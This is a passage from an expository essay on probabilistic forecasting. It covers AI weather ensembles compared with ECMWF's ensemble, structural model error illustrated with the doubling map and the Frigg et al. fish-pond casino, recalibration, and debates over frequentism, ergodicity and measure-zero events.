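In tests on 2019 weather, GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than ECMWF's conventional ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 such combinations. Its forecasts of extreme heat and wind also had higher relative economic value, especially for users whose protection is cheap compared with their possible loss.

ECMWF began running its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, as a regular service alongside the conventional ensemble on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that ECMWF's AI forecasts typically have errors 5–15% lower than its conventional forecasts. The AI forecasts predict the paths of tropical cyclones better, but they make the cyclones too weak. Haiden (2026) reports that AIFS ENS typically makes 10–20% fewer large errors in five-day forecasts of winter temperatures outside the tropics, though it is not always better over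 Europe. The first version was also worse than the conventional ensemble in ECMWF's own tests of temperatures high in the atmosphere.

Several studies have found that AI models underestimate record heat. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these studies compared two different kinds of forecast. An AI model trained on squared error estimates the mean of the possible temperatures, which will usually be below a record. ECMWF's single high-resolution run is one possible outcome, so it can reach extreme values more easily. During record heat, this run was warmer than the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of cases.

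They therefore compared ensembles with ensembles, using forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the CRPS of Google's WeatherNext 2 was 25% lower than that of ECMWF's conventional ensemble, and the CRPS of a system based on GenCast was 17% lower. Part of this advantage came from faults in the conventional ensemble that are easy to correct. A standard statistical adjustment lowered its CRPS by 14%, which leaves WeatherNext 2 about 13% ahead and the GenCast system less than 4% ahead. Both AI systems also forecast record heat better than the conventional ensemble, even after the adjustment.

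The AI ensembles' advantage is smaller at longer lead times and less consistent for wind. *Beyond the record* (2026) compares four of them with ECMWF's conventional ensemble. For record heat, their scores were 18–34% better at two days but only 2–10% better at ten. Some narrowing is expected, because all good forecasts eventually approach climatology. For wind in general, two of the four had a CRPS almost 20% worse than the conventional ensemble's at two days, although both forecast record winds better.

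These scores mostly evaluate each place and time separately, so they don't measure whether the ensemble members are realistic as a whole. In the example of the two towns, suppose a quarter of the members have rain in both towns, a quarter have rain in neither, and the rest have rain in only one. Each town still has a 50% chance of rain, so the CRPS is the same as before, but the half of the members with rain in both towns or neither are impossible. Beucler and colleagues warn that training on the CRPS doesn't by itself guarantee realistic relations between places or variables.

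Howard and Barnes (2026, *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*) found such a fault in a small diffusion model they had trained to forecast weekly sea levels at eight places on the US East Coast. The model had a better CRPS than climatology but did worse than climatology on a score that compares the differences between pairs of places. They also trained similar models on the equations of Lorenz 96. With up to 170 years of data, these models were still less skilful for pairs of variables than for single variables. The gap was much smaller for an ensemble that ran the true equations.

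This result doesn't show that the large weather models have the same fault. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) points out that GenCast is trained on the whole weather map at once, and Wessel and colleagues found that both AI systems beat the conventional ensemble on the energy score, which evaluates forecasts for many places together. But Howard and Barnes found that the fault in their own model hardly affected its energy score. A user like Charlotte would need a direct test of how often the forecast cold spells occur.

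## What happens to the probabilities when the model is wrong?

If a model's equations are wrong, every run in an ensemble contains the same error, so the whole ensemble can miss what happens. This is structural model error, a difference between the model's equations and the system's that no choice of parameters can remove. Smith calls it model inadequacy and finds it throughout physical science.

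### Every member shares the error

Suppose a system follows the doubling map, but the forecaster's model adds 0.001 at every step, using x → 2x + 0.001 mod 1. The starting value is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0.137 and 0.138. After n steps, the model's predicted range has the correct width but is too high by 0.001 × (2ⁿ − 1).

| Step | True range | Model's range | True chance of being below one half | Model's chance |
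|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.137 to 0.138 | 0.137 to 0.138 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.096 to 0.104 | 0.103 to 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.768 to 0.832 | 0.831 to 0.895 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.072 to 0.328 | 0.327 to 0.583 | 100% | 68% |
| 9 | 0.144 to 0.656 | 0.655 to 1, and 0 to 0.167 | 70% | 33% |
| 10 | The whole interval | The whole interval | 51% | 51% |

At step eight the two ranges barely overlap, and using a million ensemble members would only estimate the wrong range more precisely. By step ten both distributions cover the whole interval and match again, because both rules leave the uniform distribution unchanged.

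The forecaster could also vary the equations, as ECMWF does with its random factor. If each member received a random push of up to 0.001 in either direction at every step, the ensemble would cover the true range, though thinly. But its range would be almost three times too wide, and the forecaster would need to know roughly how large the model's error was.

### The demon's apprentices

In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) give Laplace's all-knowing intelligence two apprentices, both with unlimited computing power. The Senior Apprentice knows the exact laws but has inexact measurements, much like Smith's demon. The Freshman also has inexact measurements, and his model of the laws is slightly wrong. He assumes that a model close to the truth will give probabilities close to the true ones.

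The apprentices forecast the number of fish in a pond, written as a fraction r of the most it can hold. The Freshman uses a well-known chaotic rule called the logistic map, which gives next week's value as:

u = 4r(1 − r)

The true rule has an extra term. With the numbers that Frigg and colleagues used, it simplifies to:

next week's value = u − 0.02u(1 − u)

The two rules differ by at most 0.005, when u is one half. For example, if r is 0.85344, the Freshman predicts 0.50031 and the true value is 0.49531. But errors in the logistic map double each week on average, so the first week's error could grow to about 0.005 × 2⁷ = 0.64 by week eight.

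Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 possible starting states, moved each one forward under both rules, and counted how many landed in each of 32 equal bins. The two distributions overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar run in which the model gave a probability of almost 100% that the pond would be less than half full after eight weeks, when the true probability was about 10%.

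To check that they hadn't picked an unlucky start, Frigg and colleagues repeated the calculation for 2,048 random ones. They measured the difference between the Freshman's probabilities p_F and the true ones p_T with the relative entropy:

S = sum over all bins of p_F × ln(p_F/p_T)

This is zero if the distributions are identical, and it was 8.23 for the first pair at eight weeks. It was 7 or more in almost half of the repeats, and the Freshman's probabilities were close to the true ones in only about a quarter. *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, by Bradley, Frigg and colleagues, reports a less severe split for the same pond: about a third of the pairs separated dramatically, a third separated less, and a third stayed close.

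Even if the Freshman knows the exact starting state, his rule soon carries it away from the true trajectory. After 16 weeks the two distributions look similar again, as they do for the doubling map at step ten.

### Betting on the model's probabilities

The Freshman then opens a casino that takes bets on the pond four weeks ahead, when his distribution still looks close to the true one. If his model gives an event a probability p, he pays £1/p for each pound bet on it if the event happens. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each and bet a tenth of their money in every round. Each bets only on events in a fixed range of probabilities, such as between 1/16 and 1/8, and none of them knows anything that the Freshman doesn't.

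After 2,500 rounds, seven of the gamblers had at least ten times their original money and two had gone broke. Frigg and colleagues then gave the casino £1 million and ran the game from 2,048 random starts. The casino went bust within a few rounds in most runs, and the longest run lasted 40 rounds.

Such a casino is most exposed to events that its model wrongly treats as very unlikely. Suppose the model gives 0.1% to an event whose true probability is 5%. A winning £1 bet pays £1,000, so the casino pays out £50 on average for each pound staked. It can't recover this on events whose probability the model overestimates, because the most it can gain from any bet is the stake. Bradley and colleagues also tested a casino that used the correct equations. Gamblers made no consistently huge gains there, so the ruin in the other games came from the model error.

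### Smith's stronger claim

In *Accountability and Error in Ensemble Forecasting*, Smith (1995) extended Popper's idea of accountability from single forecasts to ensembles. An ensemble is accountable if no statistical test could distinguish the actual outcome from another member of the ensemble. Its probabilities can then be wrong only because it has a finite number of members.

Smith argues that model error rules out accountable probability forecasts, much as an uncertain starting state rules out accurate point forecasts. He thinks accountable forecasts "may well lie forever beyond our grasp". Smith (2016), in *Chaos and Weather Forecasting*, adds that chaos can't be the reason, because a perfect model of a chaotic system would still give accurate probabilities.

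Smith (2013) also gave an example from a real system, in which forecasts of a simple chaotic electronic circuit failed because of the model's structure. No trajectory of the model could follow the circuit past the time when the ensemble separated from it. Judd and Smith found more generally that an imperfect model almost certainly has no trajectory that fits an endless series of observations.

Chaos leaves point forecasts useful up to a horizon, so the comparison with chaos suggests only that an imperfect model's probabilities have a horizon too. The Freshman's forecasts were fairly close at two weeks and often dangerous at eight. Smith is right that an imperfect model would eventually fail some test, but we can't infer from this how soon it would fail a test that matters to a user.

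### Odds that add up to more than one

If model error makes probabilities unreliable, a forecaster could publish odds that are not probabilities. Suppose the forecaster sells tickets that pay £1 if an event happens. If the prices are probabilities, the tickets for "frost" and "no frost" cost £1 together. Bookmakers charge more than this in total to make a profit. Judd (2015), in *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models*, proposes that scientists also charge more, but only by as much as they need to avoid bankruptcy. The excess over £1 would then measure their doubt about the model.

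Suppose a forecaster knows only that the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn is between 25% and 30%, and sells tickets that pay £1 if the chosen colour is drawn. If red tickets cost 25p and black ones 75p, and the true chance of red is 30%, someone who knows this will profit on average by buying red. If the prices are 30p and 75p, buyers can't expect to profit from either ticket anywhere in the range. These prices add up to £1.05, and the extra 5p matches the 5-point uncertainty in the chance of red. Judd works out such odds only for cases like this, in which the type of model is right but its probabilities are uncertain. He leaves aside the harder case in which the balls aren't well mixed and no fixed probability is right.

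Frigg and colleagues tried a cruder method on the harder case. The Freshman's casino now sold no ticket below a minimum price, whatever probability his model gave. If the minimum is 20p and the model gives an event a 95% probability, a ticket for the event costs 95p and a ticket against it costs 20p, for a total of £1.15.

| Minimum ticket price | Gamblers who still made money |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
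| 5p | 2 |
| 10p | 1 |
| 20p | 0 |

A minimum price of 20p kept the casino open, but it makes the prices hard to use in decisions. The builder in the frost example should act when the probability of frost is above 10%. If he treated the prices as probabilities, he would protect his concrete every night, because no ticket costs less than 20p. Frigg and colleagues leave open how people should make decisions with such odds.

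The Freshman also needs to know how high to set the minimum. Frigg and colleagues could find a high enough price because they had the true rule and could see who won. A real forecaster would need a long record of forecasts and outcomes to tell whether 20p is enough, and could also use that record to correct the probabilities directly.

Another response is to keep ordinary probabilities but average over many models, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. Frigg and colleagues object that nobody can define the set of all possible models or justify one way of weighting them, and that the models we can run may all be wrong. Averaging might still help, but the models can share errors, just as the members of a single-model ensemble do.

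### Does the fish pond generalize?

A failure in one pond doesn't show that other models fail the same way, so Frigg and colleagues offer a general argument based on structural stability. A system is structurally stable if any small enough change to its equations leaves its set of trajectories nearly the same. This is typical of smooth flows on two-dimensional surfaces, which can't be chaotic, but Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that it isn't typical of systems in general. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should first argue that it is structurally stable. They accept that the last step of their argument, from unstable equations to diverging probabilities, is plausible but unproved.

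The philosopher Eric Winsberg and his co-authors dispute this argument in *An antidote for hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017), saying that it would undermine much of climate science if it were correct. The title refers to the "hawkmoth effect", Erica Thompson's name, by analogy with the butterfly effect, for the damage done by small model errors. They accept that model error in some cases seems to destroy a forecast's skill faster than ordinary chaos does, but ask how common such cases are. They also object that structural instability isn't the same as "structural chaos", in which small changes to a model cause large changes in its ensemble predictions.

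Two simple rules support this objection. Under the rule x → x, every state stays where it is. If we change the rule to x → 0.9999x, every state eventually drifts to zero, so the original rule is structurally unstable. Yet after 100 steps the two forecasts differ by only 1%.

The doubling map is the opposite case. It is structurally stable if we treat 0 and 1 as the same point. The model that adds 0.001 at each step has a trajectory that always stays exactly 0.001 below the true one, and the forecaster can find it by starting 0.001 too low. But an ensemble that starts from the correct range still gives the wrong probabilities at step eight. A proof that a system is structurally stable or unstable therefore doesn't show whether a forecast is reliable.

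Nabergall and colleagues also argue that one-step error is a weak measure of how close two models are. The doubling map shows one reason, which is that the damage depends on the size of the error relative to the starting uncertainty. If the starting range were 0.01 wide instead of 0.001, the true and model ranges would overlap by at least 90% for as long as they fitted in the interval. In the 2013 version of the pond, the starting states lay within 0.007 of the true one. An error of up to 0.005 per week is small compared with the whole pond, but not compared with that uncertainty. The pond is therefore a severe test, though the problem remains.

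William Goodwin and Winsberg reply separately in *Missing the Forest for the Fish* that the pond is an argument by analogy, and that many real models differ from it in ways that weaken the analogy. One difference is that climate projections are mostly about long-run statistics, which in the pond recover by week 16.

Frigg and colleagues answer that similar equations needn't have similar long-run distributions, and that a changing climate has no invariant distribution. A simple example confirms the first point. The rule r → 3.82r(1 − r) wanders irregularly over a wide range, whereas r → 3.83r(1 − r) settles into a cycle of three values, near 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. Starting from the same value between 0 and 1, the two rules differ by at most 0.0025 after one step. But this example doesn't show that averages over a whole planet behave this way.

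Frigg and Smith (2022) maintain in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that all these criticisms fail. They claim that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, then structural error limits its probability forecasts in principle. This is narrower than the 2014 claim that the slightest structural error compromises a nonlinear model's probabilities.

Much of the dispute is about the burden of proof. Bradley and colleagues admit that they have no "hard and fast argument" that real models behave like the pond, but think that those who rely on the probabilities should show why their models don't. That is reasonable to ask of someone selling insurance, but it isn't evidence that the effect is common. *Climate modelling and structural stability* points out that the answer also depends on which changes to a model count as small, and describes research into whether adding random noise makes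 climate models more stable.

### Correcting the probabilities with past forecasts

Weather forecasters can measure the effect of model error without settling this dispute, because every day they can compare old forecasts with what happened. Suppose a model gave frost a probability of 10% on 200 past nights, and frost came on 50 of them. The next time the model gives 10%, the forecaster can announce 25%. This is called recalibration. How well it works depends on the size of the archive:

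| Past forecasts of 10% | Typical sampling error of the corrected 25% |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 percentage point |
| 200 | 3 percentage points |
| 20 | 10 percentage points |
| None | No correction possible |

The Freshman never takes this step and keeps offering odds from his raw model while the gamblers take the casino's money. Smith's imaginary gambler at Heathrow also relied on an imperfect model, but used a record of its past errors and still made money against climatology ten days ahead. The statistical adjustment that improved the score of ECMWF's ensemble by 14% is further evidence that archives can help correct for some of a model's error.

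An archive of past forecasts can't correct all of the model's error. For the doubling map, it would show that the model's range is always too high by the same amount at step eight, and the forecaster could subtract that amount. In the pond, the error depends on the starting state. Suppose the Freshman's model gives an event a 90% probability, but the true probability is 90% on half of these occasions and 10% on the other half. The event happens half the time, so the corrected forecast is 50%. This is reliable on average, but it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of occasion. It meets Judd's definition of an accountable forecast, which requires only that events given a probability p happen in a fraction p of cases, but it doesn't meet Smith's stricter definition.

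Seasonal forecasters have far fewer cases, because each year has only one winter. *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts* therefore proposes a modest standard for the best systems. Their probabilities may often be close to climatology, but users must be able to rely on those that differ substantially from it. Forecasters can enlarge the archive by running a current model on past seasons. *Atmospheric seasonal forecasts of the twentieth century* did this and found that the probabilities of very cold winters over Southern Europe were reliable. It warns that where a model's probabilities are not reliable, users should be wary of statements based on them about how much climate change has altered the risk of an extreme season.

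Long-range climate projections have no archive of past forecasts to check against outcomes. Smith (2012) calls a problem "weather-like" if forecasters have many past forecasts to check and use the same model for much longer than the period it forecasts. Smith (2014), in *Clarity before Consensus*, notes that climate is the reverse, since scientists replace a climate model long before anyone can check its 50-year forecast. They can test a model on the past climate, but a correction that works there may not hold under much higher greenhouse gas levels.

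Frigg and colleagues apply this to the UK Climate Projections of 2009, which gave detailed local probabilities for the rest of the century. They read one of these as a 50% chance that London's summer rainfall would fall by 20–30% by the 2080s. The projections combined information in a more complicated way than the Freshman did, so the pond example doesn't show that this figure is wrong. But nobody can recalibrate it the way a forecaster recalibrates a 10% chance of frost, so trust in it has to rest on judgements about the models. Thompson and Smith suggest in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect* that such judgements, often unstated, may be the main source of uncertainty in long-term projections.

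These critics all accept that carbon dioxide warms the climate. Smith calls the physics behind it "as solid as science gets", and it doesn't depend on the details of any one model. Frigg and colleagues object to much finer predictions, such as the temperature of central London's hottest day in 2080.

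## Are the probabilities of a deterministic system frequencies, and what does measure zero mean?

In a chaotic system, the long-run frequency of an event usually equals its probability under an invariant measure. But this equality fails for some starting states, and calling those states negligible already requires a measure. It is therefore difficult to define probability as frequency, although frequencies remain the main way to check probabilities.

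### The ergodic theorem and its exceptions

The American mathematician George David Birkhoff proved the main result connecting the two in 1931. Suppose that a rule f leaves a measure μ unchanged, and that μ is ergodic, meaning that any set of states that trajectories never enter or leave has measure 0 or 1. For any event A, the ergodic theorem then gives:

(number of the first n states that lie in A)/n → μ(A) as n → ∞

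This holds for almost every starting state, i.e. for all of them except a set whose measure under μ is zero.

The theorem needs ergodicity because some systems split into parts that trajectories never leave. Under the rule x → x, for example, the uniform measure is invariant, but a trajectory that starts in the lower half of the interval stays there. Its frequency there is 1, although the lower half has measure ½.

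The uniform measure is ergodic for the doubling map, so almost every trajectory spends a quarter of its time below ¼. The table shows the fraction of time spent below ¼ for particular starting points.

| Starting state | Long-run frequency below ¼ |
|---|---|
| Almost every state | 25% |
| 0 | 100% |
| 1/3 | 0% |
| 1/7 | 33% |
| 0.137 | 25% |
| A number near 0.8086, with binary digits 1100111100000000… | Never settles |

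The trajectory from 1/3 alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 and never goes below 1/4. The trajectory from 0.137 enters a cycle of 100 states, exactly 25 of which are below 1/4. But it never goes below 0.008, even though the states below 0.008 have a measure of 0.8%, so 0.137 is an exception too.

The last row adapts an example that van Fraassen (1977), in *Relative Frequencies*, credits to Rubin. The digits come in blocks of two 1s, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each new block as long as everything before it. The frequency below ¼ rises during each block of 0s and falls during each block of 1s, swinging between about one third and two thirds forever.

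Every interval, however narrow, contains infinitely many exceptional starts, because every fraction is one. A measurement of finite precision therefore can't rule them out.

This problem arises on computers. A standard computer number is a whole number divided by a power of two, and each doubling halves the denominator, e.g. 5/8 → 1/4 → 1/2 → 0. A lab exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare starts from 0.1, which should enter the cycle 1/5, 2/5, 4/5, 3/5. The computed values seem to follow this cycle at first, but then they fall to 0 and stay there. The same happens from every starting number that the computer can store, and these numbers all belong to a set of measure zero.

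Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, found systematic errors in the statistics of a wider family of such maps, which multiply by a number β instead of 2. But computed trajectories are often a good guide to long-run behaviour. Lanford, in *Informal Remarks on the Orbit Structure of Discrete Approximations to Chaotic Maps*, treats their reliability in practice as something mathematicians still need to explain. The doubling map does unusually badly because doubling is exact in binary, so rounding never supplies new digits to replace the lost ones.

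### What a measure of zero tells us

An event of measure zero can happen, even more than once. The trajectory from 1/6 goes to 1/3 and never returns, so the frequency of the state 1/6 after n steps is 1/n, which approaches zero. An event can also happen infinitely often with a limiting frequency of zero. If something happens on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it happens ten times in the first 100 days but only 1,000 times in the first million.

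We therefore can't distinguish such events from impossible ones by counting alone, because both have a frequency of zero. We also need the equations, or some other knowledge of what the system can do.

Whether an event has measure zero also depends on the measure. The mathematician Richard von Mises illustrated this with a fair die in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*. If we write 1 for each six and 0 for any other result, endless throws give an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Under the most common measure on such sequences, almost every sequence has 1s half the time. Someone who used this measure to predict the throws would be almost certain that half of them would be sixes, when the right proportion is one sixth. Von Mises said that calling a set "measure zero" without naming the measure is like giving a length as 3 without a unit.

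These sequences are also the binary digits of starting states for the doubling map. If someone chooses the digits of the starting state by throwing the die, the resulting distribution is invariant and ergodic, like the uniform one, but almost every start chosen this way leads to a trajectory that spends five sixths of its time in the lower half. Each distribution assigns probability zero to the set of starts that is typical under the other. The ergodic theorem holds for both, so it can't be used to choose between them.

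Other measures can assign different probabilities than ordinary length does and still have the same negligible sets. An example is the invariant measure of the Gauss map, which takes x to the fractional part of 1/x and produces the digits of continued fractions. This measure gives the lower half of the interval a probability of 58.5%, but *Prime numbers in typical continued fraction expansions* notes that it gives probability zero to exactly the same sets as ordinary length.

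In systems with friction, length and volume can be a poor guide to what is negligible. Suppose the state is a point (x, y) in a square of side 1. At each step x follows the doubling map, while y becomes y/3 if x was below ½ and y/3 + 2/3 otherwise. This stretches the square to twice its width, squeezes it to a third of its height, cuts it in two and puts both pieces back inside the square. The area that the states can occupy therefore shrinks by a third at every step, and after 50 steps it is less than two billionths of the square. The attractor has an area of exactly zero, yet all the long-run probability lies on it. Volume also shrinks in Lorenz's 1963 model. With the usual settings, any cloud of states loses volume by a factor of about 860,000 per unit of model time.

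The invariant measure gives probability zero to everything off the attractor, so the ergodic theorem guarantees nothing about trajectories that start there. Almost every point in the square is off the attractor. In this example, two trajectories with the same x get three times closer at each step, so a trajectory that starts off the attractor soon behaves like one that starts on it. In general, mathematicians look for a "natural" invariant measure, one that matches the frequencies from a set of starting points with positive volume. *Thermodynamic Formalism in Neuronal Dynamics and Spike Train Statistics* traces the theory of such measures to work by Yakov Sinai, David Ruelle and Rufus Bowen in the 1970s.

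### Can we define probability as frequency?

Frequentists avoid the choice of measure by starting from frequencies. The simplest version, finite frequentism, defines the probability of an event as its relative frequency in a finite set of actual cases. The philosopher Alan Hájek has collected fifteen arguments against this view and another fifteen against defining probability by an infinite sequence. *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* (Steeger, 2022) examines both definitions and replies to the second set of arguments.

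Hájek's strongest objection to finite frequentism is that finite records can't produce all the probabilities that science uses. In n cases, a frequency can only be a multiple of 1/n, so three tosses of a coin can't give heads a probability of one half. No finite record can give an irrational probability such as √½, the exact value of the 71% in the earlier example of a changed rule. Finite frequentism also gives a probability of zero to any event missing from the record. Hájek summarizes his view as "good methodology, bad analysis", meaning that counting is a good way to estimate probabilities but doesn't define what they are.

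Limiting frequentism defines probability as the limit of the frequency in an infinite sequence, so probabilities need not be multiples of 1/n. Von Mises called the sequence a collective and required that the frequency of each outcome approach a limit, and that this limit stay the same in any part of the sequence selected by a rule that uses only earlier outcomes. The second requirement, randomness, rules out predictable sequences. For instance, the trajectory from 1/3 is in the lower half at every second step, which gives the right frequency of ½, but a gambler who bets on the lower half only at those steps always wins. Hans Reichenbach, the other main defender of the limiting view, did not require randomness.

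Von Mises defended the use of infinite sequences, which nobody has ever seen, by pointing out that geometry uses infinitely long lines even though every line we encounter is finite. He would give a probability to a single event only as a member of a sequence, and he dismissed questions such as how probable it is that Napoleon existed. On this view, a 70% chance of rain on Thursday has to be a statement about a series of similar days.

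Hájek objects that the limiting frequency depends on the order of the cases. Suppose an endless series of coin tosses alternates between heads and tails. We can list the same tosses as two heads, one tail, two heads, one tail and so on. Neither side runs out, so every toss still appears exactly once, but the limiting frequency of heads rises from one half to two thirds. Rearranging a finite list never changes its frequencies. Hájek also finds it bizarre to base probabilities on what would happen in an infinite series of trials that will never take place.

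Both objections are weaker for a deterministic system with known equations. Time puts the states in order, and the rule determines what would happen in an endless run. But the long-run frequency also depends on the starting state, so if the run starts at 1/3, the probability of being below ¼ would be zero. Real systems also change. The atmosphere will not run forever under today's conditions, so its equations don't specify a single endless run in which the limiting frequency of rain could be its probability.

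### Adding up infinitely many zeros

Limiting frequencies also break countable additivity, one of the modern axioms of probability that Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933. Under this axiom, if infinitely many events can be listed in a sequence and no two of them can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities.

Van Fraassen wrote that Reichenbach's definition "cannot be true", and he gives a short counterexample. Let A(1) be an event that happens only on day 1, A(2) an event that happens only on day 2, and so on. Each event has a limiting frequency of zero, so the frequencies add up to zero. But each day one of them happens, so the limiting frequency of "A(1) or A(2) or …" is 1.

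Even with only two events, each can have a limiting frequency when their joint occurrence has none. Suppose B happens on even dates during the blocks of 1s in the earlier digit sequence and on odd dates during the blocks of 0s, while C happens on every even date. B and C each have a limiting frequency of one half. They happen together only on even dates during the blocks of 1s, and the frequency of those dates swings between one sixth and one third forever.

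Van Fraassen's other main example is a machine gun that fires point-sized bullets at a target forever. The points it hits have a total area of zero, yet every bullet hits one of them. Any trajectory of the doubling map likewise visits a list of states with a total length of zero and is always in one of them. So for every starting state, including the typical ones, some event has a frequency that differs from its measure. This is consistent with the ergodic theorem, which applies to an event that we choose before we choose the starting state.

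The counterexamples show that probability can't be the same thing as limiting frequency, but they don't make frequencies misleading for a finite list of events named in advance. Van Fraassen proves that for any list of events, even an infinite one, some single sequence gives every event on the list a frequency equal to its probability. *High-Contrast Random Composites* points out that the ergodic theorem likewise holds almost everywhere for a countable list of quantities at once. A forecaster who names in advance all the temperature thresholds that users care about needs only a finite list.

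*The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Vovk, 2026) examines the two pages where Kolmogorov related his theory to experience through two principles. If we repeat a trial many times, the frequency of an event will almost certainly be close to its probability, and if an event's probability is very small, it will almost certainly not happen in a single trial. Kolmogorov added, puzzlingly, that an event of probability zero might still appear in a long enough series, perhaps once in n trials, giving a frequency of 1/n.

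This seems wrong if someone names the event beforehand. In a series of n trials, the probability that it appears at least once is at most the sum of its probabilities in the separate trials, which is zero. Countable additivity extends this result to an infinite series. But Kolmogorov made his remark before introducing the axiom that implies countable additivity, and Vovk proves that the remark is consistent with the earlier axioms. There is a measure under which the event has probability zero in every trial but is certain to appear at some time. For any number of trials fixed in advance, it is certain to appear only after them.

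A simpler example of the same kind is a lottery over all the whole numbers that favours none of them. Each number has probability zero, but one must win. Countable additivity forbids such lotteries, and Kolmogorov thought it almost impossible to explain what this axiom means in terms of experience. Steeger defends the axiom by assuming that nature makes no leaps, so that as events become more and more alike, their frequencies should too.

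Under the standard axioms, it therefore matters whether someone names an event of probability zero in advance. Any number that comes up in a uniform draw had probability zero, but if someone correctly predicts that it will be exactly 1/3, we should doubt that the draw was uniform.

### How frequentists reply

Steeger accepts many of Hájek's criticisms of infinite sequences, but argues that frequentists can use the limit without assuming that an infinite sequence exists. The ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3/r, where r is the radius, so it approaches zero as the sphere grows. Zero is a good approximation of the ratio for a very large sphere, even though no infinite sphere exists. Steeger likewise treats a probability as a limiting value that describes actual, finite frequencies to within a stated tolerance.

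For a coin toss, a probability of one half is good enough if the tolerance is 0.05. Steeger cites work by Persi Diaconis and colleagues, who argued from physics and from many trials that a tossed coin lands on the side it started on about 51% of the time. Someone who wants a tolerance below 0.01, and has about 250,000 tosses to check it against, would need to classify outcomes as "same side or other side" instead of "heads or tails".

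This reply avoids the problem of order, because the frequencies that matter are finite. But it also means that a probability is no longer a unique number. Values of 0.5 and 0.5001 can describe the same tosses equally well, and Steeger says that we choose between them by convention. This matters little for a coin, but for an event with a probability of one in a million, a tolerance of 0.05 would make almost any small number acceptable, so the tolerance would have to be far smaller.

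Spanos (2017), in *Frequentist Probability*, starts from a statistical model instead of a sequence. For a coin, the model might assume that the tosses are independent and that each has the same probability p of heads. The frequency of heads then approaches p with probability one, by the strong law of large numbers. Spanos argues that this justifies calling p a long-run frequency if the data pass tests of the model's assumptions. We can then treat the data as a "truly typical" outcome of the model and simulate the long run on a computer.

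The doubling map starting from 1/3 would soon fail the tests. Its first ten binary digits are 0101010101, and ten independent tosses of a fair coin alternate perfectly with a probability of only 2 in 1,024. But a starting state can have a thousand digits that look random and then nothing but 0s. It would pass every test on the first thousand steps, yet its long-run frequency below ¼ would be 100%. Spanos acknowledges that the strong law describes only the limit and doesn't show how accurate a frequency is after n trials.

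Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023), in *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability*, reject this use of the strong law. "With probability one" means that the exceptions have measure zero under the model's own measure, and they ask what justifies a frequentist in using that measure. Like von Mises, they start from a sequence, but they drop his assumption that its frequencies settle. If an event's frequency keeps moving back and forth between one third and two thirds, they assign the event that whole range instead of a single probability. They cite experiments in which frequencies did not stabilize even over very long periods, but they accept that no finite record can prove or refute the existence of a limit.

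### Does "almost every" already assume a probability?

Critics object similarly to the ergodic theorem, which appears to derive probabilities from the equations alone. To conclude that a particular system will be below ¼ for a quarter of the time, we must believe that its starting point isn't one of the exceptions. The theorem doesn't establish this, and a starting point chosen with the die would be an exception.

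Treating "almost every" as a frequency too would lead a frequentist into a regress. It would require an endless series of runs, each with a new starting state, in which exceptional starts have a frequency of zero. But we could say only that almost every such series has this property, and that "almost every" would need an explanation too. Hájek and others have raised similar objections to frequentists' use of the strong law of large numbers.

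But the theorem does give us more than we assume. Suppose one person thinks all starts are equally likely, and another thinks starts near 1 are much more likely than starts near 0, with a density of 2x. Both give probability zero to any set of length zero, so both must be certain that the long-run frequency of values below ¼ will be exactly 25%. They only have to agree on which sets are negligible, and the equations determine the frequency. The charge therefore succeeds against anyone who defines all probability as frequency, but not against someone who is willing to assume that the start has some density.

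### Probabilities that come from the starting state

Laplace treated probability as a measure of what a person knows, so he did not need to define it by frequency. In a deterministic system, a person can assign degrees of belief to the possible starting states and use the equations to carry them forward. This gives a probability even for a single event, such as rain next Thursday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Ergodic Hierarchy* takes this approach, but requires the beliefs to agree with objective facts about the system, including its invariant measure. It notes that many writers on ergodic theory instead interpret the measure as an average over time.

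Different people can start with different beliefs, so some physicists and philosophers, including Sheldon Goldstein, appeal to typicality instead. They argue that to explain why a gas spreads through a room, it is enough that the overwhelming majority of its possible starting states lead to this result. They use a measure only to call a set of states very large or very small, and don't interpret its other values as probabilities. On this view, the 25% for the doubling map is a frequency that typical trajectories share. This approach needs fewer assumptions than a full set of beliefs, but its supporters must still justify measuring the majority by volume, and it gives no probability for a single run a few steps ahead.

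Henri Poincaré's method of arbitrary functions explains why people with different beliefs can reach the same probabilities. He considered a wheel with many narrow sectors, alternately red and black. A slightly harder push changes the result from red to black, and a little more changes it back to red, so each colour corresponds to many thin bands of possible pushes. If neighbouring pushes are about equally likely, the probability of red is about one half, whatever the overall distribution of pushes.

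The doubling map works the same way because repeated doubling stretches any smooth distribution until it covers the interval many times. Suppose three forecasters know that the starting value is between 0.137 and 0.138. The first thinks all values in this range are equally likely. The second uses a density that rises steadily from zero across the range, and the third uses one that falls steadily to zero. The table shows the probability each forecaster gives that the state is below one half.

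| Belief about the start | Step 6 | Step 9 | Step 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher values more likely | 0% | 48% | 50% |
| All values equally likely | 0% | 70% | 51% |
| Lower values more likely | 0% | 91% | 52% |

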